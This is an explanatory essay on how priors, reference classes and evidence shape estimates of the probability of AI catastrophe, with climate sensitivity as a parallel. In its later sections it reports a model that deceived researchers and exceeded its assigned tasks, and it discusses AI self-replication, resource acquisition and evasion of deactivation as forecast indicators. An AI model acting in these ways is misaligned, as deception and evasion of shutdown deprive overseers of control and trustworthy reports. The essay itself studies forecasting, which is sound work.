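Jeffreys's rule requires a statistical model of how the data arise, f(x|θ), and a one-off event does not come with one. AI catastrophe can be modeled as a single trial with an unknown chance of happening, but the Jeffreys prior for that chance is symmetric, so the probability of catastrophe is 50%. The same method gives 50% for an alien invasion or a cure for cancer. If extinction, disempowerment and neither are treated as three separate outcomes, each gets a probability of one third, and the probability of catastrophe becomes 67%. The result depends on how the outcomes are listed, as it does with simple counting.

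For a continuous quantity, Jeffreys's rule replaces the choice of parameter with a choice of model. In the earlier example, takeoff lasts between 0.1 and 10 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% if it lasts less than a year and 10% otherwise. To apply the rule, we have to imagine some way of measuring how long takeoff will last. If the measurement has the same standard error σ for every duration, the Fisher information is 1/σ² everywhere and the prior on duration is uniform. If the standard error is proportional to the duration d, the information is proportional to 1/d² and the prior is log-uniform.

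| Error of the imagined measurement | Jeffreys prior | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of years at every duration | Uniform on duration | 15% |
| The same percentage at every duration | Log-uniform | 35% |
| The same amount of speed at every speed | Uniform on speed | 55% |

These are the three answers people got by choosing the scale themselves. Two people who agree on the measurement will now agree on the probability, whether they think about duration or speed. But nobody has measured the length of a takeoff, so there is little reason to prefer one hypothetical instrument to another.

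Jeffreys' rule is more useful for quantities that researchers measure. For example, the errors in METR's time horizon estimates are roughly proportional to the horizons themselves. This supports a log-uniform prior on a given model's true time horizon, but not on the horizon at which AI becomes dangerous.

Invariance also does not single out Jeffreys's rule, because other priors may be invariant under changes of parameter too (*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*, 2016). *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) notes that when there is only one unknown, the Jeffreys prior is also the matching prior, which means that over many uses, ranges calculated to contain the truth 90% of the time do so about 90% of the time. This is a good reason to use it for routine measurements, but it offers little reassurance about a forecast made only once.

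Finally, Jeffreys priors are often improper, especially with several unknowns, according to *Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018). Data usually fix this by ruling out extreme values. Without data, someone has to set limits on the parameter, which affect the answer, as they did in the takeoff example.

### Symmetry, information and entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive priors from symmetry, using a method called transformation groups. One lists the changes that would leave the problem the same and requires the prior to stay the same under all of them. Suppose one person measures the duration of takeoff, d, in months and another measures it in years, and neither knows anything about how long takeoff will last. If they are in the same position, they should use the same function as their prior, and only a density proportional to 1/d meets this condition. If moving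 the zero point of a scale leaves the problem the same, the prior must be uniform on that scale.

Jaynes applied this idea to Bertrand's chords. He imagined someone throwing straws at a circle from so far away that small changes in the circle's size or position could not matter. The chance that a chord is longer than the side of the triangle is then 1/2, and people can test this by throwing real straws.

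The main objection is that one must already know which changes leave the problem the same. The straw thrower's poor aim justifies the symmetry in Jaynes's example. For takeoff, people know something about absolute lengths of time, such as how long it takes to train a model or build a chip factory. This knowledge makes a takeoff of three minutes a different problem from a takeoff of three years, so the symmetry that would have justified the log-uniform prior does not hold.

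José-Miguel Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979. A reference prior maximises the information expected from many repetitions of an experiment, so that the prior has as little influence as possible relative to the data. With a single unknown, it usually coincides with the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the user has to rank them by importance, and the ranking can change the result. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* also objects that the method depends on how information is measured and does not always have a solution. It accepts reference priors as a shared fallback when prior information is missing, provided nobody treats them as representing ignorance. A more basic difficulty with using them for AI catastrophe is that there is no experiment to repeat.

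The maximum entropy method selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the known constraints, such as a given average. For a continuous quantity, the result depends on the base measure, so someone still has to choose a scale, as in the dispute over AGI dates.

### Climate sensitivity as a parallel

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for two decades, with much better data. Equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In the simple energy balance that Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, use as a starting point,

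S = F/L

Here F is the extra heat that the doubling traps, about 4 watts per square metre, and L is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. L is the strength of the feedback, with its usual sign reversed to make it positive. The planet warms by 2°C if L is 2 and by 8°C if L is 0.5.

Climate sensitivity (S) and feedback (L) are inversely proportional, just as the duration and speed of an AI takeoff are. A flat prior on L implies a density for S proportional to 1/S², so S is 25 times as likely to fall in a small interval around 2°C as in one of the same width around 10°C. If S lies between 1 and 10°C, the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C is 61% under a flat prior on S, 35% under a log-uniform prior and 14% under a flat prior on L. The choice of prior matters for policy because much of the expected damage comes from the highest values of sensitivity.

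In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) showed that estimates of climate sensitivity depended critically on the choice of prior as well as on observations. They proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. For warming during this century, they reported a range of 1.4 to 4.1°C. For eventual warming, their approach implied a flat prior on sensitivity. This gave a 5–95% range with an upper end of 11.6°C, which they corrected to 14.5°C in 2014 after finding errors in their calculation.

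The climate scientist James Annan objected in *Comment on Frame et al.* (2006) that this rule is self-contradictory. Suppose a measurement gives 2 with a standard error of 0.5. Someone interested in the quantity itself uses a flat prior on it and gets a 2.3% chance that it exceeds 3. Someone interested in its fourth power uses a flat prior on that and gets a 7.8% chance that it exceeds 81. Since 81 is 3 to the fourth power, the rule gives two probabilities for the same claim. Annan also argued that a flat prior is far from representing ignorance, since it makes a climate sensitivity between 10 and 20°C ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5°C.

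Annan and Julia Hargreaves proposed using priors that reflect what scientists already believed. They reject the flat prior on sensitivity and find that reasonable assumptions put the upper 95% limit close to 4°C, according to their abstract, reproduced in Curry's *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). They tested a prior based on expert opinion and another with a long upper tail, and concede that no prior represents complete ignorance. Curry, also a climate scientist, thinks scientists know too little for any such calculation to set a reliable limit.

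Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, applied the Jeffreys prior to the data of Frame and colleagues. Their model had two unknowns, climate sensitivity and how quickly heat mixes into the deep ocean. The Jeffreys prior gave a median sensitivity of 2.4°C. Flat priors on both unknowns raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the upper 95% limit. Two other methods agreed closely with the Jeffreys result. One converted the uncertainty in the observations directly into uncertainty about sensitivity, and the other used no prior.

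At a sensitivity of 5°C and a middling rate of ocean mixing, the density of the prior behind this result is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expects most climate scientists to call the prior ridiculous, because it seems to rule out high sensitivity in advance. He replies that its shape reflects how informative the data are at each value and should not be read as a belief about the climate. A commenter on *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, disagrees and thinks the prior should describe what people knew beforehand, including the physics that makes values above 10°C implausible.

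Lewis's defence is reasonable when the data are good enough that the prior has little effect on the result. It also implies that nobody should read a Jeffreys prior by itself as a probability of catastrophe, yet someone with hardly any data about AI catastrophe would have to read it that way.

For each analysis, the next table gives the value that sensitivity has only a 5% probability of exceeding. The first three rows use the same satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere, published by Forster and Gregory in 2006. Lewis gives the figures in the first and third rows.

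| Evidence | Prior | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite measurements | Flat on sensitivity | 14.2°C |
| The same | Expert opinion or long-tailed (Annan and Hargreaves) | about 4°C |
| The same | Nearly flat on feedback | about 3.5°C |
| Three lines of evidence, 2020 | Flat on feedback | 4.7°C |
| The same | Flat on sensitivity | at most 5.7°C |

The 2020 figures come from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020), which combined studies of individual feedbacks, warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. Its main calculation used a flat prior on feedback, and Sherwood and colleagues checked the result with a prior that was flat on sensitivity up to 20°C. Changing the prior multiplied the upper limit by about four when scientists had only the satellite measurements, but by no more than about 1.2 when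 they combined all three lines of evidence. Evidence from the last ice age was especially useful, because a planet with a sensitivity above 4.5°C would probably have cooled more than Earth did.

The upper limit is higher in the 2020 assessment than in the analysis of satellite data with a nearly flat prior on feedback, so the later evidence did not just confirm the results from that prior. With more evidence, the upper limits under the two priors moved closer together, with the lower one rising and the higher one falling.

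As the prior came to matter less, scientists argued more about the data and how to interpret them. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, illustrate this using evidence from the ice age alone. With a flat prior on feedback, the assessment's figures for how much the planet cooled and why give a 90% range for sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7°C, while figures from another study published the same year give 2.6 to 4.7°C. Marvel and Webb think the choices of evidence, model and prior are unavoidably matters of judgment, and they want future assessments to state each one openly.

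Better models can narrow the range further. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) accounted for where on Earth the ice-age cooling happened, which lowered the upper limit of the estimate based on all the evidence to 4.1°C.

Climate scientists could make this progress because an accepted equation connects climate sensitivity to quantities they can measure, and because the planet has warmed and cooled before. AI researchers have no comparable equation for catastrophe and no earlier cases of it, so many people look to the history of other technologies, species and disasters.

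## Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster can avoid choosing a prior that expresses ignorance by asking how often similar things have happened. When car insurers set a customer's price, they look at how many similar drivers have had accidents. The similar drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. Anyone with the records can check the count, and nobody has to decide whether to spread probability evenly over a quantity or over its logarithm.

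Base rates have a good record in ordinary forecasting. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argue that forecasts based on similar cases are much more likely to be realistic than equally skilful forecasts based on the details of the case. The best forecasters studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. They can do this even when an event looks unique. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

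### The reference class problem

A Greek exit would have belonged to all three of those classes, which probably have different base rates. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that people can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that this problem, which philosophers usually associate with defining probability as frequency, has versions that affect other interpretations too, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief.

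The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose 65% of 50-year-old women live to 80, compared with 45% of those who smoke and 80% of those who run marathons. For a woman who does both, a doctor could use any of these three base rates, and there may be too few marathon-running smokers to provide a fourth. Devanesan (2023) argues in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that even if the doctor treats the woman's chance of living to 80 as a degree of belief, the doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief.

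Alexander offers two reference classes for AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none of them killed humanity, which suggests a base rate of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as when *Homo habilis* led to *Homo erectus*. By Alexander's account, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a base rate of about 100%. People on LessWrong call arguing back and forth with competing classes "reference class tennis".

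Neither 0% nor 100% is a sensible probability, because the next case can differ from all the earlier ones. Estimating a probability from a class in which the event has never happened, or has always happened, therefore requires a prior. Alexander's counts give 0.5% and 96% with the Jeffreys prior, and 1% and 93% with Laplace's rule.

Freitas-Groff collected many more reference classes. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species went extinct shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average great ape species accounts for the extinction of a sixteenth of megafauna species. For inventions that seemed threatening, he used the Jeffreys prior, and his results imply a record of about 80 inventions in about 7 categories.

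The table combines his figures with Alexander's and adds a class containing only the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Wherever the table gives a count, the probability comes from the Jeffreys prior.

| Reference class | Record | Prior for human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | average of estimates for 50 years | 0.005% |
| Major inventions | 0 of 100 | 0.5% |
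| Threatening inventions | 0 of about 80 | 0.6% |
| Categories of threatening inventions | 0 of about 7 | 6% |
| Technological revolutions | 0 of 2 | 17% |
| Mammal species, next 100 years | projection from their current status | 16% |
| Megafauna species after humans arrived | about half lost | 50% |
| Megafauna, average per great ape species | half divided by 8 | 6% |
| Megafauna, average per primate species | half divided by 450 | 0.1% |
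| Species with a more intelligent successor | 12 of 12 | 96% |

These priors cover only extinction, but AI catastrophe also includes permanent disempowerment. That is closer to what has happened to gorillas, which still exist but whose survival depends on what people do. Freitas-Groff's reference classes suggest that AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources people now have, and that the chance of extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall between the two ranges.

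### Classes compared with parameters

Anyone who uses a base rate applies the principle of indifference to the members of a class, and so treats whatever sets AI apart from the other members as irrelevant. Someone who classes AI with inventions ignores that AI, unlike a printing press, can make plans. Someone who classes it with species ignores that people design and train it. A uniform prior on the duration of takeoff applies the same principle, since it gives a year near the beginning of the range the same probability as a year near the end.

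The base rate also depends on how past cases are grouped. Sorting 80 inventions into 7 categories raises the prior tenfold, although the history is the same. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species raises the share of megafauna lost from 50% to 67%.

But people can use facts to argue about classes, which they can rarely do about scales. Freitas-Groff does not count one species evolving into another as an extinction, which would probably remove several of Alexander's dozen cases. Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence alone does not seem to be enough to give one species control over another. Each predatory mammal species that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores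 had no such effect, so a newcomer's goals seem to matter as well as its abilities.

People can also test a reference class by checking other predictions it gives. Someone who used humans' effect on large animals to predict the effect of other great apes would have expected enormous losses and been wrong. Tests of this kind are harder for human extinction. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it, so any living observer will find that no invention has caused human extinction, however dangerous inventions have been.

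Scientists estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that the same method would work for deaths caused by AI, because there are too few to establish a trend and because a trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

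Arguments from base rates are often called the "outside view", but the term now covers much more. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists other uses, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and objects that the other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. One reviewer of the post still finds the term useful for describing reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms.

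Yudkowsky accepts base rates when there are perhaps a dozen past cases and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. No class in the table meets both conditions for superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, but it makes the table more useful for understanding a disagreement than for settling it.

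### Choosing or combining classes

The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works for car insurance, where a company can narrow the class by age and city and still have thousands of drivers. For superhuman AI, the narrowest class is machines more intelligent than their makers, and it has no members. Getting any data requires a wider class, and widening it to include inventions gives a very different probability from widening it to include species. The class of technological revolutions is still narrow, with only two members, so its 17% estimate comes almost entirely from the Jeffreys prior.

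Another approach is to mix the classes. If someone gives a weight w to successor species and the rest to major inventions, then

P(extinction) = 0.96w + 0.005(1 − w)

The last column below shows what would happen if the record contained 1,000 harmless inventions instead of 100.

| Weight on successor species | 100 inventions | 1,000 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
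| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 29% | 29% |
| 50% | 48% | 48% |

In every row except the first, which has a tiny weight, the probability is almost the same as the weight, and ten times as much data about inventions barely changes it. Two people who accept both base rates can state probabilities of 1% and 10% because one gives successor species a weight of 0.5% and the other gives them 10%, and neither the history of inventions nor the history of successor species contains those weights.

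Freitas-Groff sets his weights by judgment, giving the most to intelligent species and the next most to known extinction threats. His weighted arithmetic mean for extinction within 50 years is about 4%, but his weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%. Kokotajlo criticises the common habit of averaging several methods with intuitive weights, and says that neither Tetlock's advice nor the results of forecasting tournaments support it.

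Hierarchical models try to learn from the data how much the classes have in common. They treat each class's rate as a draw from a wider distribution with mean μ. If a class has n members and s catastrophes, its estimated rate is

(s + κμ)/(n + κ)

where κ is larger if the classes resemble one another more. For example, if μ is 5% and κ is 10, the estimate for technological revolutions falls from 17% to 4%, because the model borrows information from the other classes. This is a real improvement for small classes.

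However, the formula returns μ for a class with no members, and μ depends on which classes someone chose to include. The average of the rates for major inventions, technological revolutions and successor species is 38%. Adding two classes with rates of 1% each lowers it to 23%.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, reach a similar conclusion about statistical methods in general. Such methods can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once. For example, a hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can find out which groupings work. But the methods can't solve the problem for an individual case, such as AI catastrophe.

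### Whether any class is good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is similar enough to extinction from AI to justify a probability that governments could use. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. They place extinction from AI at the other end of the range, arguing that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

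A forecaster without a reference class could rely on a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. AI forecasters are left with personal judgment, and the thought experiment about the two forecasters showed that a track record cannot establish whose judgment to trust about very rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained probability is not such a reason. If it bans the open release of AI models, for instance, the companies and researchers who lose out can fairly ask where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, but this largely misses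 their point, since they agree that one can give a probability for a unique event.

They seem to go too far in saying that we can learn nothing from the comparisons. The effect of humans on other species is some evidence about what happens when a much more capable group uses resources without regard for others. But the priors range from 0.005% to 96%, which is far more than the 20% variation that insurers can tolerate.

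### Doubts about high estimates

Some critics argue that published probabilities are probably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. A common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several low numbers has a reason to report a higher one.

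In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that arguments are selected in a similar way. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will rarely spend years writing rebuttals, so the published arguments can look one-sided even if the truth isn't. He thinks probabilities of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong, but his own estimate is still about 10%.

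A risk estimate can also be too high because it was selected as the highest of several. Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of one in a million, and estimates of them are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 30 times too high. If estimates are typically off by a factor of a hundred, the highest will be about 1,000 times too high. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) applies this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to existential risks. The correction depends heavily on how large the errors are assumed to be, and nobody can measure the errors in estimates of AI risk.

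David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most sustained academic case against high estimates. In a series of blog posts, he concludes that estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude and sometimes rest on very slim evidence. His best-known paper on AI disputes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* describes his argument that fifty years of rapidly improving hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. An influential argument for AI risk depends on the hypothesis, so he thinks people should become less confident in that risk.

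Whether the gains are diminishing depends on how one measures intelligence, as the chess ratings showed. Thorstad also acknowledges, in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that other researchers have built models that support rapid growth, and that many people now worry about AI for reasons that don't involve an intelligence explosion.

His criticism supports demanding evidence more strongly than it supports a particular low number. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes him as doubting that abstract arguments provide much evidence. Someone who shares that doubt will stay close to their starting probability, so they need a reason to base it on the record of inventions rather than the record of species.

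### Deciding without an estimate

People still have to make decisions when nobody will give them a probability. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that they have no alternative to rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA had to decide whether to launch or wait without a large set of past launches to settle the disagreement.

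Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution. Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the danger, much as an emergency room treats a possible heart attack as real until tests rule it out. Each rule makes sense when the mistake it guards against is much worse than the opposite mistake, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a mistaken restriction would do and how likely a catastrophe is.

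A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a related objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter replies that governments should also check whether those policies help if the risk is high.

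Growiec and Prettner, who also see no precedents or close analogies, ask what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer is a threshold rather than an estimate of the risk, so the planner must still judge whether the real risk is above or below it.

Overestimating the risk can do harm too. Thorstad notes that charitable money for AI safety could instead save lives now, at about $5,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. Suppose the same sum spent on AI safety would reduce the probability of extinction by a hundredth of its current value. It would then save more lives on average if the current probability is above 0.25%, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Most of the classes in the first table give a higher probability than that, but known threats and the average primate give a lower one. A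 donor who refuses to choose between the classes still has to decide which cause to spend the money on.

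## Whether evidence removes the dependence on the prior

The standard Bayesian answer to disagreement about priors is that enough evidence will settle it, as it largely did for climate sensitivity. To see how much evidence this takes, it helps to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if a catastrophe is coming)/P(evidence if none is)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 10 to 99, or 9%. Someone who started at 50% goes from even odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. The table extends the example to more discoveries of the same strength.

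| Discoveries | Person who started at 1% | Person who started at 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 82 points |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 49 points |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 points |

The first discovery makes the percentage-point gap between the two people's estimates much wider, and they roughly agree only after three. The discoveries have to be independent, so three articles about one experiment count as one discovery. Someone who starts at one in a million reaches only 0.1% after three discoveries, and someone who starts at exactly zero stays there regardless of the evidence.

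People converge in this way only if they keep finding evidence that fits one theory better than the other and agree on which theory it fits better. Both conditions are doubtful for AI catastrophe.

### Evidence that fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it nearly the same value based on the available evidence. The chance that a giant asteroid will hit Earth is canonical, because astronomers can measure orbits without waiting for an impact. The author argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, partly because another year without one fits safe and unsafe theories equally well, which the author calls evidential screening.

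How much a year without an AI catastrophe counts against the theory that AI is dangerous depends on when the danger is expected to arise. If AI has had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the four years since the release of ChatGPT, the probability of seeing none was 81%, compared with 100% if AI is harmless. Someone who started with a 50% probability on each theory should lower the first to 45%. But most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from much more capable systems, so the record is no evidence against their theory.

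The author even claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place. This doesn't hold for the theories people defend. If superhuman AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Theories written in different languages

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, a Bayesian might give more weight to the simpler one. The prior based on program length, from the debate about scheming, formalizes this by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit in its program. The length of the program, and therefore the weight, depends on the programming language.

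The essay illustrates this with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom recently compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which AGI is an incoming asteroid. Theories that end in catastrophe might be short in a language with short terms for the ways AI can be misaligned, while theories that end well might be shorter in a language with short terms for institutions and how they adapt. The two men are only examples, and the essay notes that Bostrom's own analysis works with any probability of catastrophe from 1% to 99%.

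Suppose there are only two groups of theories, a high-risk group that implies a 60% chance of catastrophe and a low-risk group that implies a 1% chance. If a language makes the high-risk group d bits shorter than the low-risk group, the high-risk group gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵈ). If a language makes it d bits longer, its weight is 1/(1 + 2ᵈ).

| Advantage in bits, d | Catastrophe, if the language favours high-risk theories | Catastrophe, if it favours low-risk theories |
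|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 3 | 53% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% |

In the last row, the odds that the two languages give to the high-risk theories differ by a factor of about a million. A user of the second language would need six discoveries, each shifting the odds by a factor of ten, to reach the odds that a user of the first started with.

The invariance theorem limits the disagreement. The lengths two languages give a theory can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. The author expects this translation program to be very long for frameworks as different as these. If so, the limit allows almost any disagreement. But a long translation program doesn't show that the disagreement exists, because both languages could still make the same theories short.

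### Opposite readings of the same event

People can also disagree about whether a piece of evidence makes catastrophe more or less likely. The essay's example is a new AI model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it would raise their probability of catastrophe, while someone who expects the news to frighten governments into regulating AI might lower theirs.

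The author models the resulting gap as a random walk. In the simplest version, each piece of evidence widens or narrows the gap between two people by one step, and q is the share that widens it. If the gap is ten steps wide and q is below one half, closing it takes 10/(1 − 2q) pieces of evidence on average. That is 10 pieces if nobody disputes which way the evidence points (q = 0), 50 if q is 40%, and 500 if q is 49%. If q is above one half, the gap tends to grow and may never close.

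In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

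Two people who start with the same 20% probability of catastrophe can reasonably draw opposite conclusions when a leading model deceives its testers and the company then shelves it. Suppose Ingrid thinks the deception is 80% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if not, and that the company would then shelve the model half the time in either case. Her likelihood ratio is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5), or 2.7, which raises her probability of catastrophe to 40%. Pavel thinks the deception is 60% likely in either case, but that the company would then shelve the model 30% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 70% of the time if not. His ratio is (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.43, which lowers his probability to 10%.

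Both have followed the rules of probability, but they disagree about how often models deceive testers and how companies respond. Evidence on those two narrower questions could bring them closer to agreement.

### What the proofs establish

The mathematical appendix to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proves that two probabilities will stay apart if the evidence never favours either group of theories by much and the two languages favour opposite groups. The proof does not show that AI meets these conditions. The paper says that evidential screening "proves" that data cannot settle the question, but the appendix only defines evidential screening, and a real problem may or may not fit the definition. The paper also assumes that switching frameworks reverses which futures count as simple, since nobody has written either framework out as a program and measured it.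 The share of evidence that people read in opposite ways is also an assumption.

Taken strictly, screening would apply to asteroids too. A theory in which gravity stops working in 2030 fits every orbit astronomers have measured, but they ignore it because it is needlessly complicated in any language a scientist would use. The case against a canonical probability of AI catastrophe therefore depends on the claim that people don't agree to the same extent about which theories of AI are needlessly complicated. That claim is plausible now, but could stop being true as the field develops.

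A second argument applies to definitions of catastrophe that include a permanent loss. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Any program that decides whether a simulated future is a catastrophe by looking at a finite part of it will therefore get some futures wrong. This makes permanent disempowerment hard to define, but it matters less for the stated probabilities. The minimum error guaranteed by the proof halves with each bit added to the program, so for a detailed definition it could be far too small to notice. Forecasters who ask about extinction by 2100 mostly avoid the problem.

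A reader objected more broadly in the comments that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the question with existing information. The reader argued that aliens whose planet no meteor had ever hit could still use physics to work out what a Moon-sized one would do. Similarly, people know a great deal about algorithms, politics and economics, and both sides of the argument about AI constantly appeal to that knowledge. The author replied that the aliens agree on how meteors work, whereas the mechanism is what people dispute about AI, and that unlimited computing power cannot supply missing data.

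Relevant evidence seems to be common. For example, experiments on whether alignment training generalises can produce results that some theories of AI predict better than others. But the conclusions of an ideal reasoner, who could work out what every theory implies about every known fact, are a poor guide to what people will agree on in the next few years.

As a practical remedy, the paper proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. They would also agree on which direction seeing it should shift their probabilities.

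### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Researchers had already looked for events of this kind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to follow up its tournament. The project brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

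The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's shift owed little to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

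The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. To measure its effect, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. The table shows the pair with the typical effect, under the names used in the study.

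| Situation | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| They do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using 22%, the geometric mean of their odds, the researchers expect the gap to shrink by about 1.2 points to 21.5 points, which would leave about 95% of the disagreement. The rounded figures in the table give a reduction closer to 1 point.

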